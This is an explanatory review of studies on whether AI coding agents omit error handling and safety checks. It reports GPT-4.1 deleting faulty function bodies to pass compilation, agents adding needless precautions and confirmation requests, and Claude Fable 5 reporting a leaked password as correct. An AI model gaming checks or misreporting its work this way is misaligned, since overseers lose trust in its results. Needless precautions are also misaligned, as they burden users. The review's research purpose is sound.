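# Whether AI coding agents systematically omit error handling and safety paths

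## Error handling, safety paths and what systematic omission would mean

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a test runner. Agents now submit complete pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project reviews before merging. Any serious program needs code to handle problems such as missing files, lost network connections, malformed input and unauthorized requests. Some suspect that coding agents omit this code, or write it badly, more often than human programmers do.

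The happy path is the route a program takes when every input is valid and every operation succeeds. The error path is the code that runs when an operation fails or an input is bad. In Python, Java and many other languages, an operation reports failure by raising an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. Programmers put an operation that might fail in a "try" block and the response to a failure in a handler just after it. C uses an older convention: a function returns an error code, and the caller has to remember to check it.

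A safety path is any code meant to prevent or limit harm, and error handling is one kind. Input validation rejects bad data, and access checks reject people without permission, before the program acts. Cleanup code closes files and releases locks whether the operation succeeds or fails. Shutdown code runs when the operating system signals a program to stop. In a server, it should refuse new requests, finish or save the work in progress, and then exit, because otherwise that work is lost. Timeouts limit how long a program waits for a reply. A missing timeout is easy to overlook because the program keeps waiting instead of raising an exception.

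*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, all from well before coding agents. In 48 of these failures, most or all users lost service or data. Incorrect handling of errors that the software had explicitly signalled caused 92% of those catastrophic failures and 25% of the milder ones.

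### One function in four versions

Suppose a function must fetch an account balance from a remote service. The service's library either returns a complete reply or raises an exception, and every caller passes a valid account number.

```python
# No handling
def get_balance(account):
    return bank.fetch(account, timeout=5).balance

# A specific catch: retry, then raise
def get_balance(account):
    for attempt in range(3):
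        try:
            return bank.fetch(account, timeout=5).balance
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise

# A catch-all that returns 0
def get_balance(account):
    try:
        return bank.fetch(account, timeout=5).balance
    except Exception:
        return 0

# Checks for cases that cannot occur
def get_balance(account):
    if account is None:
        return None
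    reply = bank.fetch(account, timeout=5)
    if reply is None or reply.balance is None:
        return None
    return reply.balance
```

The version without error handling may well be right. If the service is down, the exception passes to the code that called the function, and if nothing there catches it, the program stops with a message that gives the failing line. On a banking website, the caller probably catches it and shows "balance unavailable", a choice that shouldn't be made inside the function.

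The retrying version catches only timeouts, which are often temporary and so worth retrying. If all three attempts fail, it raises the same exception, so callers still learn of the failure.

The catch-all catches every exception, including one raised by a typo in its own code, and returns 0 as a fallback, a substitute value for when the intended operation fails. A customer with 5,000 in the bank then sees an empty account, and no record shows that something went wrong.

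The last version has three checks that can never fire, given the library's guarantees, and it doesn't handle timeouts. If a later bug did trigger one of those checks, the function would pass on an empty value that would cause an error in other code.

The number of try blocks doesn't show how well a function handles errors. The retrying function and the catch-all each have one, but the retrying function is sound and the catch-all is the worst of the four. The bare function and the one with useless checks have none.

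System designers have long defended leaving out try blocks. *The Error Model* (Duffy, 2016), an account of the experimental operating system Midori, separates recoverable errors from bugs. A dropped connection is recoverable, and programmers have to plan for it because it happens even in correct programs. A bug is unexpected and leaves the data in an unknown state, so Midori ended the whole process at once. Erlang programmers follow a similar practice called "let it crash", in which small processes fail and a supervisor process restarts them. Duffy also warns against putting a single try block around a large stretch of code, because the same response to many different failures is almost certainly wrong for some of them.

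The same argument broke out after an outage at the internet company Cloudflare, where code that expected at most 20 items in a list received more and crashed. Many people online thought the programmers should have handled the error. The forum post *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* argues that no handler at that spot could have repaired the damage, and that robustness comes from testing, isolation and duplicate components. A commenter who had run large systems partly agreed, but replied that those protections eventually fail too, and that a sensible, tested behaviour for the 21st item might stop the failure from spreading. Anyone who counts omissions has to take a side, because the two sides would disagree about whether the same code is missing error handling.

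### Missing, wrong, swallowed and excessive handling

Studies of AI-written code often merge four outcomes that have different causes and different remedies.

| Outcome | What the code does | In the balance function | Closest CWE entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing responds to the error, here or in any caller | One timeout kills a nightly job halfway through | 248 (uncaught exception), 252 (unchecked return value) |
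| Wrong | A handler runs and does the wrong thing | One timeout shuts down the whole website | 755 (improper handling), 460 (improper cleanup) |
| Swallowed | A handler catches the error, then neither reports it nor acts on it | The function returns 0 | 390 (detection without action) |
| Excessive | Code guards against errors that cannot occur | The checks for empty values | None |

The organisation MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software flaw. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* groups 24 CWE entries under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", one of the ten categories in a well-known ranking of web security risks. None of the 24 describes excessive exception handling, so a study that counts flaws by these entries will not count it, even though a common complaint about models is that they catch too many exceptions.

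Incorrect error handling can look almost correct. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a function that sends a web request and must raise the library's own exception, with the server's message and status code, if the request fails. The model put the check in the right place and called the right constructor, but it used three names that the project does not define, so the code did not compile. A compiler catches that mistake, but wrong handlers that compile are worse. In the file system HDFS, Yuan and colleagues found a handler that shut down the process on any error, though the programmers had meant it only for mismatched software versions. As a result, a brief glitch in the central server took down every storage node.

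Swallowed errors can stay hidden for a long time. When Duffy's team moved Microsoft's Speech Server to Midori, they found that 80% of requests in Taiwan Chinese were failing and that clients were getting gibberish back. The original code had silently dropped an error code. Researchers differ, though, on what counts as swallowing an error. Yuan and colleagues count an error as ignored if the handler only logs it, and by that definition ignored errors caused 25% of the catastrophic failures. Developers had logged all but one of those errors, so only one would count as swallowed if logging were accepted as reporting.

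When an error occurs, a security check that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open allows it. MITRE's *CWE-636* traces failing open to a wish to "fail functional", that is, to keep a product running and save on administration and support. In its example, a network switch whose address table overflows may start broadcasting traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's.

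A reader can't always tell from the failing code whether it fails open or closed. If a shop calls the balance function to decide whether a customer can pay, the 0 blocks the sale, and the check fails closed by luck. If a bank calls the same function to check that an account is empty before closing it, the 0 lets the bank close an account with money in it. Audits can fail open too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit in the software around a working language-model agent whose summary counted only checks with the result "fail". Checks that crashed had the result "error" and weren't counted, so the audit reported that every rule held.

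### What "systematic" requires

A few bad error handlers in AI-written code are weak evidence of systematic omission, because people write them too. If the omission is systematic, AI agents should leave out error handling and safety checks more often than people do in comparable code. This should hold across models and programming languages, even when the user asks for safe code. The agents' mistakes should also be concentrated in safety paths rather than spread throughout the code.

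Human-written code also has many error-handling faults. Yuan and colleagues wrote a simple checker for careless error handlers, Aspirator, and ran it on nine production systems whose developers already used bug-finding tools. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. A fair test therefore compares AI code with human code of similar language, size and, where possible, project. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) came close to this by running the same checkers on about 507,000 human functions in Python and Java and on versions that three models wrote from the same descriptions. Catching overly general exceptions was among the most frequent alerts in the human Java code, with 9,749 cases. The AI functions were also shorter on average, and a function that attempts less has fewer places to go wrong. The fairest measure would be problems per operation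 that can fail, but such operations are harder to count than functions or lines.

In the same data, whether AI code had more defects than human code depended on the model and the language, so a result from just one of either can easily mislead. Qwen2.5-Coder had defects of some kind in 27% of its Java functions, against 34% for people, but in 62% of its Python functions, against 55% for people. DeepSeek-Coder reached 70% in Java. These models are old and the figures cover all defects, but the results still contradict any general claim that AI code is worse or better. Models may still share a particular habit even when their overall defect rates differ. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found generic exceptions, raised where a specific one would give the caller more information, among the top issues for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, which come from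 three different companies.

Researchers most often leave the requirement of concentration untested, meaning they don't check whether errors are more common in safety paths than in other code. A model that gets a tenth of everything wrong will also get a tenth of its error paths wrong, so only a higher rate there would suggest a problem specific to safety paths. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review since extended to early 2026, found 21 studies of flaws in generated code. Seventeen reported injection flaws, in which hostile input runs as a command. Five reported error-handling flaws, but none of those five studied that category specifically.

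The review's categories also obscure some of the evidence by splitting up gaps in safety paths. It files missing checks for null (empty) values under memory management, unreleased resources under resource management, and missing input validation under coding standards. Basic and Giaretta report that Liu and colleagues traced 91.8% of the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's solutions to algorithm problems to missing null checks, and that Hamer and colleagues found unreleased resources in 37 of 216 ChatGPT snippets. Their review also cites studies in which AI code was safer than human code. Because it excluded work centred on agents, it provides only indirect evidence about how coding agents behave.

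Asking an agent for the missing checks helps show whether it omits them by default or is unable to write them. If one sentence in the request brings them back, the model could already write them and the fix is easy. The closest evidence concerns logging, which is related to error handling and also adds nothing to the happy path. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 projects. Explicit instructions about logging were rare, at 4.7%, and agents failed to comply with 67% of the constructive ones. That is a high failure rate for a plain request, though the rate for error handling may differ.

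### How studies measure it

Researchers use hidden tests, static analysis and human review to look for missing error handling and safety paths. Hidden tests are tests that the model never saw, which researchers run on the finished program. To reach an error path, a test has to make something fail, for instance by cutting the connection or sending bad input. Hidden tests give the most direct evidence of what a program does, but they cover only the failures that someone thought to provoke.

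A project's own tests seldom run the error-handling code that agents add. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for 1,877 merged pull requests by coding agents. Tests missed 81.0% of the lines that agents had added in try and catch blocks in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java sample was only 43 lines. A passing test suite is therefore weak evidence about error paths. The study measured no human pull requests, so people may do just as badly.

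Static analysis automatically checks source code for suspect patterns without running it. It can be applied to hundreds of thousands of functions, but it cannot determine what the programmer intended, and raw alert counts can consist mostly of false alarms. Nearly half the alerts that Cotroneo and colleagues got for human-written Python came from one rule against accessing another class's internal members, which programmers often do on purpose.

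Aspirator flags handlers that are empty or only write to a log, handlers that catch too much and then abort, and handlers with "TODO" or "FIXME" in a comment. Yuan and colleagues had to add exceptions to these rules. For example, Aspirator does not flag an empty handler if the code just after it checks whether the operation produced a value. They also silenced warnings from shutdown, close and cleanup methods to reduce false alarms, so the count excludes one kind of safety path. A Java translation of the balance function that returns 0 would pass every rule, since its handler is not empty, does not abort and contains no "TODO".

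Human reviewers can look at the caller and judge whether a missing handler matters. But they are slow, so samples are small, and they apply their own standards, as the Cloudflare argument showed. How they choose cases also affects the result. Yuan and colleagues had two inspectors examine every failure separately before agreeing on it, but they sampled only failures, and they acknowledge that this excluded the many errors that programs handled correctly. Rates from different studies are also hard to combine. Basic and Giaretta decline to compare them because the tasks, datasets and set-ups differ too much.

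## Experiments on error handling in generated programs

In an early experiment, *From Misuse to Mastery* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 92 Java exercises from the tutorial site Tutorialspoint, all involving operations that might raise an exception. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of Java experience, compared the answers with Java's official documentation, which lists the exceptions that each library operation can raise. They judged the exception handling incomplete in 81 answers (88.04%). Of the other 11, four handled an exception wrongly, five misused try-catch, for instance where a simple check would have been clearer, and two followed good practice.

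Each answer got a single label, and "incomplete" took priority, so some of the 81 may also have contained wrong handling or misused try-catch. The standard for completeness was also very strict. In the paper's main example, ChatGPT's program reads and replaces items in a list without checking that the position exists. If it doesn't, Java automatically raises an "index out of bounds" exception. The researchers' preferred version checks the position first and raises the same exception, so the caller sees almost no difference. By this standard, the balance function without error handling would also count as incomplete, though it may well be correct. Ren and colleagues didn't score any human answers to the exercises, so the 88% doesn't show that ChatGPT left out more than a person would have.

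Their follow-up suggests that ChatGPT could write handlers but often chose poor ones. A general request to pay attention to potential exceptions cut the incomplete answers from 81 to 35, but wrong handling rose from 4 answers to 23 and misused try-catch from 5 to 20. Part of that rise may come from the labelling, because an answer's other faults could show once it was no longer incomplete. Most answers followed good practice only when the researchers spelled out each exception and the condition that triggers it. They then automated this step.

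### Missing conditions and missing try blocks

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) later added a comparison with human-written code. The study took 230 Java functions from open-source projects and asked four models to write each one from its description and surrounding code. The models were DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion, all small even for their time. The study excluded the quarter to a third of the answers that didn't compile and scored the rest against the original developers' code.

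The score counts conditions, the smallest true-or-false tests inside "if", "for" and "while" statements, such as whether a number is greater than 5:

```
index = (shared + α × extra) / reference − 1
```

Here "reference" is the number of conditions in the human code, "shared" is the number of those that the model also wrote, and "extra" is the number that only the model wrote. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose the human code checks that a list exists and that it isn't empty, and the model's code checks only that it exists. The index is then (1 + 0) / 2 − 1 = −0.5, and the model's code counts as less robust. If the model adds an unrelated condition, the index rises to 0 and the two versions count as equally robust.

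With α at 1, the shared and extra conditions add up to the number of conditions in the model's code, so the index only indicates which version has more conditions. Loop conditions also count, so a model that replaces a loop with a library call scores lower even though its code is just as well protected.

On average, 43.1% of the models' functions scored below the human version, 42.9% scored the same and 14.1% scored higher. The share that scored below the human version ranged from 33.9% for the larger Qwen model to 52.3% for the smaller DeepSeek model. Human functions had about two conditions each, and the models' functions had 1.4 to 1.8.

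Li and colleagues then read 400 of the low-scoring functions. More than 90% of the problems they found were missing checks, most often for null values. The other missing checks were for out-of-range numbers, a true-or-false setting, or special cases such as an empty array. Missing try blocks and incorrect checks, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", were far rarer.

That result is partly due to how the functions were selected, because the researchers read only those with fewer conditions than the human version. Their count of try blocks across all the compiled functions is better evidence. About 3% of the human functions contained one, compared with 1% to 3% of the models' functions. Java programmers usually check for foreseeable problems at the top of a function, so this sample had few try blocks for the models to leave out. But 3% is only about five functions per model,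 too few to show whether the models put their try blocks in the right places.

About 70% of the problems were on the first line of the function, where developers normally check the inputs. Li and colleagues also examined the model's word rankings at 250 places where an "if" was missing, and found "if" among the top three in 69% of them. They take this as a sign that the models could partly detect the need for a check, and they built a tool that makes the model more likely to write "if" at such points. However, they looked only at places where a check was missing, and "if" may rank just as high at the start of Java functions that need no check.

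### Error handling in scripts and whole apps

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 150 requests for small Python tools, which produced 450 scripts. The requests imitated safety managers, foremen and workers on construction sites who can't program and wanted, for instance, a tool to tell whether a 15-foot trench needs a shield. A larger model judged whether each script had basic error handling, such as a try block, and whether it followed US workplace safety rules. Two human developers graded 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with the model's judgements.

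| Model | Scripts that ran | Scripts with error handling | Running scripts with wrong safety logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 94.7% | 3.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 21.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 23.3% | 35.3% |

The models clearly differed in error handling (Cochran's Q, a test for yes-or-no results on matched tasks, was 27.30, p < 0.001). The table doesn't support Uddin's claim that the models whose scripts ran most often wrote the least defensive code. That pattern rests on GPT-4o-Mini alone, since Gemini's scripts ran about as often but had about as much error handling as Claude's.

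The set-up also gave the models little reason to handle errors. Uddin instructed them to write scripts that run without human input and to fill in realistic values for missing information. A script whose inputs are all fixed and valid has few errors to catch. The missing information was more dangerous. If a request for a trench calculator leaves out the soil type, a safe tool should stop and prompt the user for it, but a script that assumes firm soil will produce an answer that could get someone killed. Uddin counts such assumptions as failures, though the models had been told to make them.

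A try block would not help with a wrong formula either. Of the 384 scripts that ran, 45.3% had wrong safety logic. Those mistakes are on the normal execution path, so these models were unreliable well beyond their error handling.

GPT-5 has added error handling that its task did not require. In *AppForge*, Ran, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, to build 101 Android apps from written descriptions. They report that the successful apps often had more exception handling than the task required. In their example from GPT-5, a function is meant to open the settings page for an app that the user has chosen. If the page won't open, the function tries a fallback page, and if that fails too, it shows an error message.

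The example is less impressive on a close reading. The final error message is useful, but the fallback before it is at best pointless. The fallback page shows the settings of the app GPT-5 was building, not the app the user chose, so if it opens, the user gets the wrong page with no warning. The fallback also asks the phone for the same kind of page as the first attempt, so it will probably fail for the same reason.

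Ran and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models handle exceptions well, based on a crash test that fed the apps unexpected input. About half of the apps that passed every functional test crashed at least once, but every crash happened in native code, the lower-level software beneath Java, and none came from an uncaught Java exception. However, an app that catches and ignores every exception would produce the same result. The researchers also trace the native crashes partly to values that the apps passed on without proper validation, which is also a missing safety path.

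GPT-4.1 avoided errors more crudely, often deleting the contents of faulty functions when the researchers showed it its app's compiler errors. Its apps shrank from 367 lines to 58 on average, and the share that compiled rose from 6.9% to 74.3%, but most of those apps then failed to start. GPT-5 did best, but only 18.8% of its apps worked fully, even after it had a chance to fix compiler errors.

*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026), another study of whole programs, found worse runtime behavior. It sorted failed programs by their main cause of failure. For every model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two most common causes were runtime problems, such as exceptions, hangs and timeouts, and features that didn't match the requirements. The runtime category also includes programs that were merely too slow, so it overstates the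 share of failures due to poor error handling.

### Finding missing error handling in existing code

An agent that leaves out a check may still notice when someone else has left one out. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Active-SWE, an August 2026 benchmark of 400 tasks built from past bugs in popular open-source projects. The agent receives the files that the real fix changed and a list of bug types to look for, but no report of what is wrong.

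"Exception Safety", one of the six bug types, covers missing checks for null or absent values, exceptions that the code fails to handle or pass on, and "silent" exceptions, which a handler hides or doesn't log. Other safety paths fall under different types, with missing permission checks in "Domain-specific Workflow" and failures to release files or locks in "State & Lifecycle".

Agents fixed a larger share of Exception Safety bugs than of State & Lifecycle bugs, which they struggled with most, according to a chart without printed percentages. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which did best, fixed every bug in only 20.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 18.5%. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 59% of the time with a bug report and 26% without one, so it often failed to find bugs it could fix.

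These results are evidence against the idea that agents are especially bad at noticing missing error handling. They do suggest a weakness in cleanup code, perhaps because a missing null check is visible in a single function, while an unreleased lock may involve several. The agents also had help they wouldn't normally get when writing code. The instructions named the bug types, and the list of files narrowed the search. When GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had to search all of a project's source files, its success rate fell from 15.0% to 2.5%.

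### Crashing the generated code

No published experiment appears to have deliberately made operations fail in services that coding agents built with tools and tests. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) come closest in *Safe by Accident*, where they crashed code that models had written in response to a single request and then ran it again. They knew of no earlier study that had done this.

Ten models wrote Python functions for 24 everyday tasks, such as refunding an order or sending queued emails. Six were smaller coding models, with up to 30 billion parameters, that the researchers ran themselves. The other four were Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5. The test software stopped each function just before it changed a database, wrote a file or sent an email, then ran it again, as an operator would restart a failed job.

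In one example, a refund function adds 50 to the customer's credit and then marks the order as refunded. If the program crashes between the two steps, the order still looks unrefunded, and the second run credits the customer again. A database transaction prevents this by saving both changes or neither. Python's standard SQLite library opens a transaction automatically, but many applications use autocommit mode, which saves each change as soon as it is made. Mahmud and colleagues therefore tested the same code in both modes.

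With a plain request, 85% of the 2,400 functions worked when nothing went wrong. Of those, 39% left the data half-updated after a crash, even in the more forgiving default mode. Of the database code that survived every crash in that mode, 54% failed in autocommit mode, because the library rather than the code had been protecting the data. The share that failed in autocommit mode ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Some of the code looked safe because it used a Python construct that resembles a transaction but doesn't start one in autocommit mode.

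Under the strictest measure, a function passes only if it finishes its work exactly once after any crash, in both modes. Among working functions, 60% of those written by Claude Sonnet 5 passed, compared with 2% of those written by Qwen3-Coder-30B.

The verdicts depended on the order of the changes and whether the code grouped them into a transaction. Try blocks made almost no difference. The researchers tried two kinds of crash, one that raised an error the function could catch and one that killed the program outright, and the verdicts differed for only five functions.

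The stronger models could mostly write safe code when asked. When the prompt included one sentence asking for code that kept data consistent after a crash and was safe to run again, Claude Sonnet 5's share of unsafe functions fell to 3% in the default mode. Across the six smaller models, 37% of the working functions were still unsafe.

The overall rates depend heavily on the choice of jobs. In the default mode, 8% of the working functions that used only a database were unsafe, compared with 60% of those that also sent an email or changed a file. The researchers didn't test human-written code, and they note that people may rely on the same library default. Coding agents might do better because they can run tests, but much of the same fragile code would pass a test run in the default mode.

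*BackendForge* (2026) tests complete services by sending them web requests. It checks difficult cases, including input validation and whether one user can reach another's data. The strongest model passed 16 of the 56 tasks. External requests can reveal a missing access check, but not what a service does when its database connection fails.

### Needless precautions in newer models

Newer agents also guard against failures that can't happen. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. It used 200 pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact. In one version of each pair, the fact makes a precaution unnecessary. For example, a check for invalid input is useless if the project's type system already excludes such input. The tasks state the fact but never tell the agent what to do about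 it.

Even with that fact available, agents took an unnecessary precaution in 11.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% with Claude Opus 5. The other six models fell between 17.7% and 25.5%. Many of the precautions were backups, repeated tests or requests for confirmation, so these aren't rates of excessive error handling. The closest measure of that comes from the quarter of the tasks in which the failure can't occur, where the needless precautions include guards and fallbacks. On average, agents took them in 30.2% of those runs, against 39.2% when the task didn't rule the failure out, so they mostly ignored the evidence that a guard was useless.

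Tests rarely catch unnecessary precautions. Of the runs that contained one, 92.7% still passed the task's tests, and *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) likewise found that over-defensive runs succeed as often as others. But when Luo and colleagues showed 20 developers a sample of successful runs, the developers would have accepted only 38% of those with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others.

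A model can take needless precautions and still omit important ones. Claude Sonnet 5 took needless precautions in 22.2% of its runs in this benchmark, and 40% of its working functions in the crash experiment were not fully crash-safe. The two figures come from different conditions, because the model worked as an agent in one study and from a single request in the other.

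## Security benchmarks in which the request never mentions security

People who ask an agent for a feature usually describe what the feature should do without mentioning who might attack it. Several benchmarks recreate this situation by deleting code that contained a real vulnerability and having an agent rewrite it from a description of its function. Hidden tests check whether the new code works and whether the old attack still succeeds. Most of the experiments on exceptions used single requests, but these benchmarks use full coding agents with tools. They also cover other safety paths, such as input validation and access checks.

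*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 392 tasks that involved writing a web application's server code from scratch, and about half of the working solutions were insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), released in October as LSCBench, is the broadest benchmark of this kind so far.

### How LSCBench builds a task

LSCBench starts from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them from the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws in particular products. Five security experts wrote the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The set covers seven languages and 24 CWE types. None of the 24 is an error-handling type such as "uncaught exception", so the benchmark mostly measures protection against hostile input.

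Wu and colleagues ranked the CVE vulnerabilities by difficulty, based on how many files and lines the original fix changed and the size of the project. They chose the hardest in each language while covering every type of flaw, and made three tasks from each vulnerability, for a total of 450.

| Scale | What the researchers removed | Median length of the missing code |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Each complete function that the fix changed | 94 lines |
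| File | Each file that the fix changed | 480 lines |
| Repository | The whole project if it was small enough, otherwise the part around the flaw | 2,480 lines |

They removed whole functions because removing only the code changed by the fix would have revealed the fix. At the repository level, they capped most removals at 8,000 lines, so only 68 of the 150 tasks involve rewriting an entire project. In nine tasks, the missing code is the same as in the file-level task.

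An agent running the model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the specifications. It saw the vulnerable project and the tests but not the fix, and it was told not to give security advice. A second agent, which did see the fix, rewrote any statement that revealed the fix or that only the vulnerable design could satisfy. The five experts then reviewed every clause. The final specifications should be true of both the vulnerable and the repaired program, so the agent being tested is free to write either.

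The functional tests check ordinary behaviour, and the security tests carry out the attack on the running program. The experts had to rewrite both sets for the CVE cases, because many of the existing security tests only searched the source code for certain words. To catch any remaining tests of that kind, Wu and colleagues took the vulnerable code and pasted in every line of the fix as a comment. In Python, such a "narrated candidate" might look like this:

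```python
# check_inside(path, ALLOWED_DIR)
return open(path).read()
```

The safety check appears only in a comment, which Python ignores, so the program still opens any file. If this version passed a security test, the researchers dropped the task.

The original vulnerable code also had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. An agent that changed nothing had to fail both. This last control matters because attacks fail against a server that can't start, and seven vulnerabilities were excluded after an empty submission got a passing result.

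Each of six models then attempted every task once, at its highest reasoning setting and without internet access. Five ran in Claude Code, and the sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in Codex.

### Working code and secure code

The main result is the functional and secure rate, the share of tasks in which the code passes both the hidden functional tests and the hidden security tests. The rate requires both because an empty program would score well on security alone.

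| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working code | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

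At least 72% of each model's working solutions contained the vulnerability, and five of the six models had similar rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower than Qwen3.8-Max overall because less of its code worked, but its working code was about as secure.

The models differed in which flaws they avoided. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were solved securely by at least one of the six models, but only 19 by all six. Results for the same model also varied with scale. Claude Fable 5 avoided 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities at one or more of the three scales, but only 18 at all three.

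In Wu and colleagues' tests, the share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose for three of the six models and fell for the other three as the missing piece of code grew from function to repository scale. It rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 26.7% for Claude Fable 5, and slightly for Kimi-K3. The largest fall was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 22.7% to 16.0%. Some of the decline in the three models came from code that no longer worked. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that security holds steady or improves for every model as the missing piece grows. The researchers suggest that a gap inside existing code encourages an agent to recreate the original design, including its flaw, while a larger gap leaves the agent free to choose its own design. That may well explain the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol.

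### A configuration importer

In one of the Java file tasks, the agent worked carefully but still left the flaw in. The program stores settings, exports them as a ZIP archive of YAML text files, and imports such archives. The agent had to rewrite the class that does this from a 208-line specification. The specification required each file in the archive to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping", meaning a table of names and values, but let the agent choose the parsing method.

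Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote a 207-line class that called the YAML library's default parser. It compiled the project and wrote its own checks, which revealed that a corrupt archive would look like an empty one, so the import would report success with zero entries. The specification included a failure path for bad archives, so Kimi-K3 changed how its code opened the file to make that path run. All 33 of its checks then passed, as did all 14 hidden functional tests.

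Kimi-K3's code used the library's default YAML parser and failed all four security tests. In this library, a YAML file can include a tag that names a Java class, and the default parser creates an object of whatever class the tag names, so anyone who can upload an archive can make the server run code of their choosing. The security tests used such tags to create files on the server and make it contact another machine. The library also has a safe mode that rejects the tags. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used it and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 also used the default parser, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file didn't compile.

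The corrupt archive would have led to a swallowed error, but Kimi-K3 found and fixed the problem without help. It checked for damaged input, which the specification mentioned, but not for malicious input, which the specification omitted. An agent can handle errors well and still miss other safety paths, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

### Local checks and unstated policies

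Wu and colleagues grouped the 24 flaw types into eight families by the defence each type needs. The figures combine all six models and all three scales.

| Family | Vulnerabilities | Functional and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Unsafe loading of data, as in the YAML case | 7 | 19.0% | 19.7% |
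| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch, and the usual defence is to check a length or check for a null value. In server-side request forgery, an attacker supplies an address that the server then fetches, which can expose files or internal systems closed to the attacker. In information exposure, a program's output reveals something it should withhold. In the last two rows, three of 126 attempts and one of 144 produced secure solutions.

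Their explanation is that agents write a protection unasked when the need for it is visible in the code they are writing. A good programmer checks that a list isn't empty before taking its first item, even when not thinking about security. The protections at the bottom of the table depend on an unstated policy, such as which files a server may read at a stranger's request. To add them, an agent would have to consider how people will use and attack the finished program.

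Three of the examples fit this well, including one from the image library libheif. The missing function follows a chain of references from an edited image back to its source, and in a malformed file the list of references may be empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list, and Qwen3.8-Max did so without discussing the case in its working notes. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the check, as the original programmers had, and its version crashed on every malformed file.

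All six models failed on LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server. The missing function fetches whatever an address points to, which may be a file on the server's own disk. The real fix is a single check that the file is inside the folder for models. None of the agents included this check. In GPT-5.6 Sol's version, for example, a client could read the server's list of user accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol had tested its function, but only with files inside the permitted folder.

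The third example is syft, a tool that lists the components inside a piece of software. The agents had to restore a small block of settings containing a key and a password. All of them copied the style of the neighbouring settings, so syft printed the password in reports that its users publish. The field was called "password", so Wu and colleagues are too generous to the agents when they argue that no line of the code reveals what the value is. However, according to the specification, this block appears in both kinds of output, so printing it looked intended. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the values appeared in the output and reported this as correct behaviour.

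The detailed figures fit the division between local checks and policies less neatly. Deciding who has to log in is a matter of policy, yet agents avoided missing authentication, where the program fails to check who the user is, in 33.3% of attempts, about as often as they avoided null-value flaws (32.4%). Within the injection family, they avoided flaws that let input run as a system command in 34.7% of attempts, but flaws that let input run as program code in only 4.9%. Some of these flaw types have very few cases, and missing authentication has only two. The results for the bottom two families are more convincing, despite covering just 15 vulnerabilities in total, because every model did badly on both.

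The agents often omitted even local checks. More than half of the working code in the memory-safety tasks was vulnerable. The agents write such checks more often than they work out a policy, but they do neither reliably.

### Adding a reminder

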